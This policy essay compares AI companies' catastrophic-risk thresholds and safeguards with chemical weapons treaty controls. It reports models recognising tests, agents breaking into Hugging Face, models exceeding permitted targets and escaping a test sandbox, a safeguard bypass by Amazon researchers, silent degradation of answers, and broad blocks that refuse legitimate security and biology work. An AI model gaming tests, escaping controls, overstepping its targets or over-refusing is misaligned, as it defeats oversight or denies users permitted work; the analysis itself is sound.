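Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 8 July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

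The weapons in CB-2 must also be capable of causing events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. Few chemical weapons are likely to qualify, because chemicals do not spread from person to person, so in practice CB-2 mostly covers biological weapons. The Convention applies even to a chemical weapon that fits in a perfume bottle. A model that helped a government choose a poison to use on one prisoner would be helping it break the treaty, but might not reach either of Anthropic's thresholds.

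OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level. The table's OpenAI definitions come mainly from the 2025 version, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes that version's High levels. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and the table gives those from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

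| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | CB-1: significant help to people with basic training. CB-2: a substitute for world-leading specialists in developing new weapons | High: meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people | Enough help to people with low to medium resources to add harm on a severe scale |
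| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without people | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | High: like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or can automate any Google team that improves AI |
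| Acting against human control | Could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Related abilities under study, no threshold | Levels for reasoning that could undermine human control |
| Manipulating people | No threshold | No threshold | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high |

Anthropic's definition of double speed is unusually exact. If a normal year's improvements in hardware and methods are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing, a year at double speed would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase, because it would contain two years of progress. Most of the other definitions depend on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful".

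The developers also disagree about which capabilities belong on the list. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although one of its models has proved very good at finding software flaws. OpenAI's staff select areas by five criteria, all of which a capability must meet, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks*. These criteria resemble the Convention's guidelines for listing a chemical, but they leave out a major consideration, legitimate use.

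The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a common list. Developers of the most capable models can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It names four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But each developer defines its own levels within those categories. OpenAI wrote a separate document for the EU's rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and acknowledges that its older framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so a single model can fall under two sets of definitions from the same company.

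### Who decides, and what follows

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company. Both must approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rival models create much the same risk anyway. Anthropic must get an outside review if the trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the threshold for AI research and the company withholds significant parts of the report from the public.

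OpenAI also judges its own models, and its leaders decide after an internal advisory group makes recommendations. Models rated High need safeguards before release, and those rated Critical also need them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then unreleased model. It had rated no earlier model above High. After more tests, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, and added isolated test environments, stronger encryption of the weights and monitoring of risky actions, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*.

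That decision delayed work on a valuable product, which is evidence that a company can apply a threshold against its own commercial interest. But it came weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, when a reassuring verdict would have been hard to defend. A company under less scrutiny might reach a different verdict, and no outside body would have to confirm it.

Anthropic's protections depend on which threshold a model crosses. For CB-1, the company promises programs that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and better security for the model's weights. For CB-2, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of requests. It also recommends that the whole industry meet a higher standard at CB-2, which would probably require security that can withstand most attacks by leading state hackers.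 Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

The argument is plausible, and the Convention addressed the equivalent problem by binding almost every state to the same schedules. Without such an agreement, Anthropic's position leaves the strictest rules as recommendations. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that the 2026 policy abandons Anthropic's earlier commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk.

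Companies can also rewrite their lists much faster than states can. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, while the Convention's members took more than 22 years to make their first change to the schedules. Speed is useful when the technology changes every few months, but it also means that a developer can move a threshold as one of its models approaches it. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*.

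Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that regulators take over some of these decisions from companies like his own. In November he called for compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, with regulators able to block both commercial releases and internal training, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Such a regulator would have more power over AI than the OPCW has over chemical products, but it would still need a reliable way to measure what a model can do.

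### How developers measure a capability

When OPCW analysts test a sample from an ink factory for sarin, they look for a molecule with a known structure. Another competent laboratory with suitable equipment should get the same result from that sample, regardless of how cleverly anyone might use it.

Developers test a model by asking it questions about dangerous areas of science, giving it a simulated computer network to break into, or having experts spend days trying to extract useful help from it. They may also run an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who have only other tools. Each method measures the model together with the instructions, software tools and time that the testers gave it, so better instructions or an extra tool can raise the score without any change to the model's weights.

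Test results also depend on the number of attempts. If a model solves a task one time in ten, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but one who makes ten independent attempts has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. The chance of success over repeated attempts is the relevant figure for an attacker who can easily recognise a working answer.

Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year of testing and admitted that some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. Testers had not always kept the best of several attempts or had the model reason step by step before answering. The company thought it unlikely that these omissions had hidden much ability. That may be right, but they could only lower scores, so any resulting error would make a model seem less dangerous than it was.

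A test can prove that a model has an ability, but a model may also fail because the testers did not try hard enough or lacked the right tools. *Double-edged tech*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that some abilities may also appear after testing. For example, a developer might test a model that can only write text, and a customer might later connect it to chemistry software and a cloud laboratory. The test would not cover what the customer could then do with the model, even though its weights had not changed.

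Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, unlike a chemical such as thiodiglycol, whose structure does not change under inspection. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Finally, uplift depends on what people could have done without the model. OpenAI defines its High level for biology and chemistry relative to the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as a baseline for CB-2. A fixed date is sensible because, if testers compared each model with the one before it, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model reaching the threshold. But it makes the experiment harder, because people in the comparison group have to work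 without the AI tools they now use every day.

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Determining whether a bottle contains sarin does not depend on such subjective judgments.

### A laboratory trial and a company's judgment

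The best direct evidence on novices comes from a randomised laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of biological tasks. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group.

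The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in 2025, but only weak evidence against a moderate one. The models did not appear to help novices complete the whole sequence, and the barrier of hands-on skill that the OPCW's experts emphasised seems to have held. However, the percentages represent just four people in one group and five in the other, and with groups of that size the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, although the differences were small enough to be chance.

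Four months later, Anthropic said in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that a newer model, Mythos 5, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" when it has no safeguards. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

Both findings can be true. Mythos 5 is about a year newer than the models in the trial. Anthropic's statement also concerns well-resourced groups, which can hire people who already know how to work in a laboratory. Such a team might save months by avoiding a bad plan, whereas even a good plan may be of little use to a novice whose cells keep dying. The evidence differs too, because the trial counted completed laboratory work, while Anthropic drew an overall conclusion from its own assessment of the model. The trial is easier for outsiders to check, but Anthropic's assessment is closer to the threat that CB-2 describes.

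Neither finding establishes how much a 2026 model would help a novice. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary, Anthropic judged that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably crossed CB-1, partly because it gave specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time. That is serious, but it does not prove that someone with an undergraduate degree could complete the work. A larger trial with current models would be a better test.

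Two weeks before publishing its judgment on CB-2, Anthropic changed the threshold's definition, which it called a clarification. The old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new one requires the model to substitute for world-leading specialists, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic wanted to keep Mythos 5 below the threshold, but "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" sounds closer to the old definition than to the new one. In the 2019 dispute over Russia's proposed chemicals, the OPCW's staff gave their own assessment, but nobody outside Anthropic had a comparable role in the CB-2 judgment.

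### The argument that the danger lies in general ability

Even perfect tests would not answer a deeper objection to listing capabilities, which is that most harmful projects consist of harmless tasks. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers has to read technical manuals, write and debug programs, keep track of what has failed, and write convincing emails. Office workers and programmers ask AI models to help with each of these tasks every day. A model that does all of them well and can work for hours without help will also be good at the break-in, even if its developer never trained it for that.

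Improvement also carries over from one area to another. A model that becomes better at finding its own mistakes in mathematics may become better at finding them in a laboratory plan. If so, a list of dangerous abilities describes the results of general improvement without limiting the improvement itself. Anthropic's reasoning supports this view, since the company fears that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that all the other threats on its list would develop very quickly.

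CFG also argued that existing controls on dual-use goods depend on identifying particular uses of a technology, which is difficult when even the developers struggle to discover everything a model can do. An organisation such as the OPCW might lack the expertise to recognise a general scientific ability that helps with both chemistry and biology. CFG was unsure whether the OPCW or an AI regulator should act first if a model became dangerous in this way.

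OpenAI moved towards this position on 30 November 2026, when its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, with proof of adequate safeguards at each successive threshold. It favoured setting the thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Raising that probability to one half would lower the perplexity to 2, so a lower score means better prediction.

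A single number is closer to the Convention's tonnage thresholds than anything in the older policies, and a regulator could use it without predicting which harm comes next. But it is a poor measure so far. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI also computed its published values on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Inspectors would need a shared text that no company had trained on. Even then, the number would not distinguish a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents from one that explains them.

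The best reply to the argument from general ability is that some harms depend on specific knowledge that few customers want. General intelligence helps a chemist, but making a known nerve agent also requires particular facts about ingredients, conditions and handling. A developer can block those facts and still sell help with homework, accounting and most of chemistry. The customers who want the blocked facts are mainly defence laboratories and a few researchers, whom a company could check individually.

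The reply is much stronger for known weapons than for new ones. The knowledge behind a known weapon consists of specific existing facts, so developers have something definite to block. Nobody has yet written down how to make a new weapon, so a model that helps design one would have to work from ordinary science, and the better its general reasoning, the fewer forbidden facts it would need. A developer might therefore be able to separate the capability in CB-1 from the rest of a model, but the one in CB-2 is close to general scientific skill.

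Separating dangerous requests from harmless ones can be expensive even for known weapons. Amodei listed Anthropic's "crazy aggressive bio filtering" among the decisions that had cost it something, and Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, agreed that together these decisions had cost it substantially. Few customers want a biological weapon, but many ask questions about viruses, and a filter cannot always tell a medical student from someone planning an attack. The developer therefore loses legitimate business too.

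### The Convention's guidelines applied to three capabilities

The following exercise applies the guidelines for listing chemicals to three capabilities that developers already worry about. It is the author's own and not any government's proposal.

| Guideline | Detailed help with making a nerve agent | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past use or risk of harm | High risk, since people have repeatedly used nerve agents to kill | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 | No history as a weapon, but could speed up other dangerous abilities |
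| Legitimate use | Little, mainly research and protection | Very large, in every industry that uses computers | Large and growing, mostly inside AI companies |
| Schedule that fits best | Schedule 1 | Schedule 3 | Schedule 3, if any |

An AI's ability to help make a nerve agent fits Schedule 1, the Convention's strictest list, almost as well as sarin does. A government could forbid companies to offer that ability to the public and license a few exceptions, as Britain does for Schedule 1 chemicals. The listing would have to be narrow. If it also covered predicting toxicity, which drug companies need to do, a looser schedule would fit better.

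Finding software flaws, by contrast, has a commercial market too large for the strictest controls, as phosgene does. According to Mathur, Amodei said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that this was representative of what AI was uncovering across the industry.

Yet OpenAI gave this capability its highest rating, Critical, in Astra. The Convention's negotiators would have put it on their loosest list because of its commercial market. The approaches differ because OpenAI's criteria measure only danger, while the Convention's combine danger with commercial use. Each approach has some merit, but also a drawback. Ignoring commercial use may lead to controls that industry will not accept, while deferring to it means lenient controls on a dangerous capability once enough people pay for it.

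Automated AI research is an even clearer example of the problem. It resembles a precursor because its danger comes mainly from what people could make with it. Claude already "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks at Anthropic, a figure that Calvin cited against the company. Under the Convention's criteria, that much legitimate use is a reason to put the capability on the loosest list, and the reason will become stronger as the automation spreads. But Anthropic recommends some of its most demanding industry-wide precautions for this capability, and Amodei wants legal limits on AI systems that improve their successors.

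Putting the ability to find software flaws on the loosest list would impose only light duties on producers and none on their customers. A regulator would learn which companies sell the ability but almost nothing about the people using it to attack hospitals. The treaty's tonnage thresholds would not help either. A small amount of phosgene can harm only a limited number of people, whereas one copy of a model can search thousands of systems for flaws, and its owner can copy it again for almost nothing.

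A government could try to divide the capability by keeping the search for flaws in a customer's own programs on the loosest list and putting the development of working attacks on other people's hardened systems on a stricter one. Far fewer customers need help building such attacks, and most are security firms that a developer could identify. But defenders often have to build a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious, and two firms may use the same software. The model would do nearly the same work in both cases, so the developer would have to check who the customer was and whether they had permission to test the system.

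## AI models released in public and restricted versions

Anthropic has made a similar distinction in its own products since September 2026. Anyone can use its public model, Claude Fable 5.1, to look for flaws in software, but a customer who wants to build a working attack has to apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.1. The two are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI also sells a public model and offers its strongest hacking abilities only to customers it has checked. Both companies are trying to restrict a small part of a product while selling the rest, and their 2026 releases give some idea of the drawbacks.

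### One model under two names

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of security teams and companies that run critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic restricted the whole model, so people outside the group could not use it even for ordinary work such as accounting.

On 9 June Anthropic began to restrict only some uses. According to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two products share one underlying model. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale to everyone, but added classifiers, which are separate programs that detect forbidden requests and stop the main model from answering them. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user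 sees a notice. The Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 without the blocks on cybersecurity requests.

An outside partner, which Anthropic does not name, tested Fable 5 with single requests for help planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them.

Switching to a weaker model makes a block less annoying. A student who asks about cell division probably gets a good answer from Opus 4.8. A professional who tests companies' defences by attacking them loses much more. The Decoder reported that Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, while Opus 4.8 scored 40 per cent.

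Anthropic also announced a restriction on using Fable 5 to develop advanced AI models. Instead of switching to Opus 4.8, Anthropic would make Fable 5's own answers less effective without telling users. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2026), who believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions. A chemical company can check the schedules to see which of its products they cover, but Fable 5's customers would have had no way to tell that they were getting worse answers. Some of those customers may have been building models to compete with Anthropic's.

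### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, even people who used Fable 5 only for spreadsheets (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access returned the next day.

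Anthropic concluded that the Amazon researchers had not found any special ability, because weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and some rivals' products, could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order closed a product for 19 days over abilities still available elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion. It reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre also considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. But officials may have worried less about those flaws than about how soon someone had got past the safeguards.

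Anthropic repaired the model by training a new classifier that stops the Amazon researchers' method more than 99 per cent of the time, but the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Under the Convention, a factory that makes a minor mistake in its declaration corrects the form and keeps selling. Fable 5's customers, by contrast, lost the whole product because one part of it seemed unsafe, and the version they got back was slightly less useful.

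### How Anthropic narrowed the blocks

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it thinks are harmless. A classifier that stopped only plainly dangerous requests would miss some borderline ones, so the company adds what it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company blocked almost everything in biology because, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it would otherwise have had to hold the model back for weeks or months while it built more precise safeguards.

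Anthropic has since narrowed the range of requests it blocks. In August a retrained classifier cut blocked biology requests by about 85 per cent, so Fable 5 could explain a patient's test results or help with coursework. In September, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company began letting the public model find flaws in software. Users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks per session.

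Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. In early testing, it blocked about 60 per cent fewer cyber requests and about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Two successive falls of 60 per cent would combine to make a total fall of 84 per cent, but this is only a rough guide, because the September figure covers Claude Code alone and the November figure covers several products.

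All these figures come from Anthropic. Better filtering explains only part of the improvement, because some of the September drop came from allowing something that Anthropic used to block. A more accurate classifier helps honest users without helping attackers, while a looser rule helps both, and the published percentages combine the two effects.

Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, in which a security professional attacks a client's system with permission. It also blocks most biology research and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. According to the Anthropic system card for Fable 5.1, that model's cyber safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable model.

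### Who gets the restricted versions

Customers who need the blocked abilities can apply for trusted access, in which a company unblocks them only for vetted users. The table describes the main schemes. The details of the first three come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Scheme | Who can apply | What it allows | Checks and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Identity or business check; decision usually due in two days |
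| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised attacks on computer systems, writing exploits | Proof of security work, background checks; decision due in two weeks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers | In-depth review with the US government; no target date |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Professional biology research and development | Set up with the US government |
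| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Finding flaws, reviewing code, checking repairs | Only on systems the user owns or has permission to test |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved defenders | Confirming exploits and advanced research, with special cyber models | As for Daybreak Blue, plus restrictions on network addresses for high-risk tools |

The checks on individuals are fairly light. Someone who hunts for bugs alone needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small penetration-testing firm without an industry accreditation has to show much more, including a year-old business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work for a client. Anthropic requires records of what approved users do, with some exceptions for organisations with special privacy terms. It forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data at every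 level.

OpenAI set up its two tiers in August. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models with safeguards adjusted for security work, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained specially for that work. Customers may not pass either kind of access on to their own customers, according to OpenAI's help page.

In September, OpenAI began selling Astra, the model it had rated Critical for cyber abilities. It started with selected organisations and planned to give paying ChatGPT users access within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to the Free Press Journal. OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

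Two months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model for this work. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse, according to *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA).

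OpenAI's approach therefore differs a little from Anthropic's. The company keeps some of its best hacking ability in a specialist model that the public cannot use, which is more like keeping a dangerous chemical in a separate plant. But the separation is incomplete, because OpenAI considered Astra itself dangerous enough for its highest rating.

### What the restrictions cost

Most customers seem to lose little to the safeguards, which triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions in June. But the rate varied widely between customers, since a lawyer might never have seen a block while a virologist would have seen them constantly.

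Anthropic's test results give a better measure of the loss in ordinary programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding skill, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8. Opus 4.8 completed the tasks on which Fable's cyber safeguards intervened. Mythos and Fable are the same model, so the safeguards probably explain most of the gap, which is about 8 per cent of Mythos's score. That loss is noticeable on a general coding test, and a company that mainly writes security software would presumably lose more.

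Security staff were complaining well before Fable appeared. In April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code had begun blocking work on exploits that it had accepted days earlier. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026), published that month, describes asking for help with new configuration options in Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. Claude Code told Helton that he appeared to have broken Anthropic's usage policy.

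Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August many cyber defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quoted Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, as saying that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of blocked requests. These accounts show that the problem is real, but they don't show how many sales Anthropic lost.

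Biologists have probably lost the most from the restrictions. Anthropic's own protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Mythos 5.1 later designed proteins to attach to 12 biological targets, an early step in making many medicines, and nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the usual 10 to 15 per cent. Anthropic was advertising its own product, but two outside organisations tested the proteins in the laboratory.

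A drug company that bought Fable could not use it for this kind of work. In August Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models, and its access programme for life scientists was only enrolling its first participants. Anthropic had acknowledged that the broad blocks would frustrate legitimate users.

Customers also objected when Anthropic decided in June to store all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic from businesses, for 30 days to look for misuse. Anthropic then let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without this storage while it prepared a system that keeps the records on the customer's own cloud servers. More than 100 customers helped develop the system. The chemical companies had negotiated over trade secrets for similar reasons.

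The classifiers are smaller than the models they check, so running them should cost much less than producing the answers. Safeguards also require skilled staff. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

Anthropic does not recover these costs by charging more for the restricted version. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same price, $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) a customer sent and $50 per million the model wrote. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that this was twice the price of the Opus models. Anthropic evidently thought customers would pay extra for Fable 5 despite the blocks. In November it cut the prices to $8 and $40, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Dissatisfaction with the safeguards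 could explain the cut, but so could competition and cheaper computing.

### Why hacking is difficult to separate from programming

An attacker looking for a way into a program does much the same work as a programmer trying to fix a crash in it: reading the code, working out what happens when the program receives unexpected input, and running tests until it fails.

General improvements in coding tend to improve hacking too. Anthropic tests its models on 1,829 already published software flaws. Mythos 5.2, the restricted model, rediscovered 89.6 per cent of them. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells as a less capable general model, rediscovered 81.3 per cent with its safeguards off. Mythos is clearly better, but withholding only Mythos would leave most of this ability on sale. Anthropic therefore puts cyber safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models too, and the access programme covers all three families.

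Letting the public find flaws but not write exploits is a sensible compromise, because finding flaws is the part defenders most often need. But it offers limited protection, since someone who learns about a flaw from Fable can write the exploit by hand or with another model. Exploits are also becoming quicker to write. Mythos took 31 minutes to produce one for a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' report on the June launch. A hospital that takes a week to install Microsoft's fix would be exposed for most of that week to anyone with a comparable model.

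The same skill can do a great deal of good. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox's maker, Mozilla, told Anthropic that successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that the model also helped researchers write working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet.

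The Vanguard USA put the cost of the Linux search at $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per flaw. That is cheap for a company trying to protect millions of computers, and would also be cheap for a criminal gang, which needs only one usable flaw.

The best argument for trusted access is that it gives defenders time. The Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for about two months before the public could buy Fable 5, and could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. But most organisations were not partners. Some security researchers also complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model without permission. An open-weight model may be weaker than GPT-6 Cyber, but it is fairer to compare it with the restricted product that an ordinary defender can get.

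### Blocking help with chemical weapons

In earlier models, Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, so other customers would hardly have noticed the restriction.

Anthropic was no longer certain that a narrow block was enough for Fable 5, because the model was better at real scientific work and a well-resourced group could make dangerous research look like an ordinary project. At launch, the company blocked most requests about biology and chemistry. After the August improvements, questions about toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, although drug companies need to work in both fields. The blood pressure medicine captopril, for example, came out of research on snake venom.

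The chemical industry gave up sarin but could continue toxicology research. Anthropic wants a similar arrangement, but it cannot yet distinguish dangerous uses from legitimate ones reliably enough, so for now it restricts much more of its product than the Convention's logic would require. The amount of legitimate use it blocks could fall quickly if its classifiers keep improving as they did between June and November, but could rise again when a more capable model gives the company new reasons to be cautious.

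### Companies as licensing authorities

Britain licensed eleven organisations to handle Schedule 1 chemicals in 2025. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, a large number because defending computers is a common occupation. An official can get to know eleven licence holders and their workplaces, but a software company with thousands of approved users has to rely mainly on documents and automatic monitoring.

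Unlike a British official who licenses sarin, Anthropic also sells what it licenses. It decides who may use Mythos, earns money from those it accepts, and competes with some of them. Its product Claude Security uses Mythos to scan customers' code, and large business customers can use Claude Security without joining the access programme. Another security firm cannot yet get approval for a product that lets its customers put questions to the restricted models directly. This rule may have good safety reasons, since Anthropic would not know who was asking the questions, but it also protects Anthropic's product from competition. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion. A rejected applicant may apply again after seven days, but Anthropic makes that decision too.

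The US government has some influence over who gets access. It approved the return of Mythos 5 after the suspension, and it takes part in reviews for the highest tier. In September only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to include foreign ones. A French hospital could therefore face attackers with powerful AI while its own defenders waited for permission from Anthropic and the US government. The Convention lets its members trade even Schedule 1 chemicals with each other for permitted purposes, so it does not favour one country's firms in this way.

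Checking customers also does not stop a model from exceeding its instructions. OpenAI, whose own test led to the break-in at Hugging Face, would have passed any identity check. The developers have tried to correct this in training. In one test designed to draw models beyond their permitted targets, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds 0.07 per cent of the time, compared with 5.51 per cent for its predecessor.

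Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weak test environment and gave them tasks, most of which they could complete only by escaping. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the environment in 39 per cent of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent. However, the 5.2 models suspected that they were in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, so they may behave worse with real customers. Three outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, tested the underlying model before its release.

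The developers acknowledge that the safeguards are imperfect, and the safeguards leave the dangerous ability in the model. Fable has the same weights as Mythos, so a thief who copied them would have the full model without the classifiers. The chemical case differs in this respect, because a company that makes only ink has no sarin to steal.

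## Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

An AI developer would be in the ink maker's position if its model had never learned anything dangerous. Someone who stole the weights would get no help with a weapon, and the developer would have less need for classifiers that get in the way of virologists. Models pick up most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when they learn to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Several research groups have therefore tried removing dangerous text before training begins. In small models, this has removed a good deal of dangerous factual knowledge with few drawbacks, but there is much less reason to expect it to remove a skill such as hacking.

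### How filtering works

The developer first has to define the forbidden subject, usually by collecting examples of text that belongs to it and text that does not. The developer then uses these examples to build a filter, which may be a list of suspicious words, a small AI model that scores each document, or both. Finally, the developer runs the filter on the training data, which can contain hundreds of millions of documents, and discards those that look too suspicious. A stricter filter catches more dangerous text but also discards more harmless text.

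The developer then trains a model from scratch on the remaining text, trains another of the same size on the unfiltered text for comparison, and gives both the same tests. Ideally, the filtered model should do no better than chance on the forbidden subject and as well as the unfiltered model on everything else. Tests on neighbouring subjects are the most informative, because a filter aimed at biological weapons is much more likely to damage a model's knowledge of biology than its knowledge of history.

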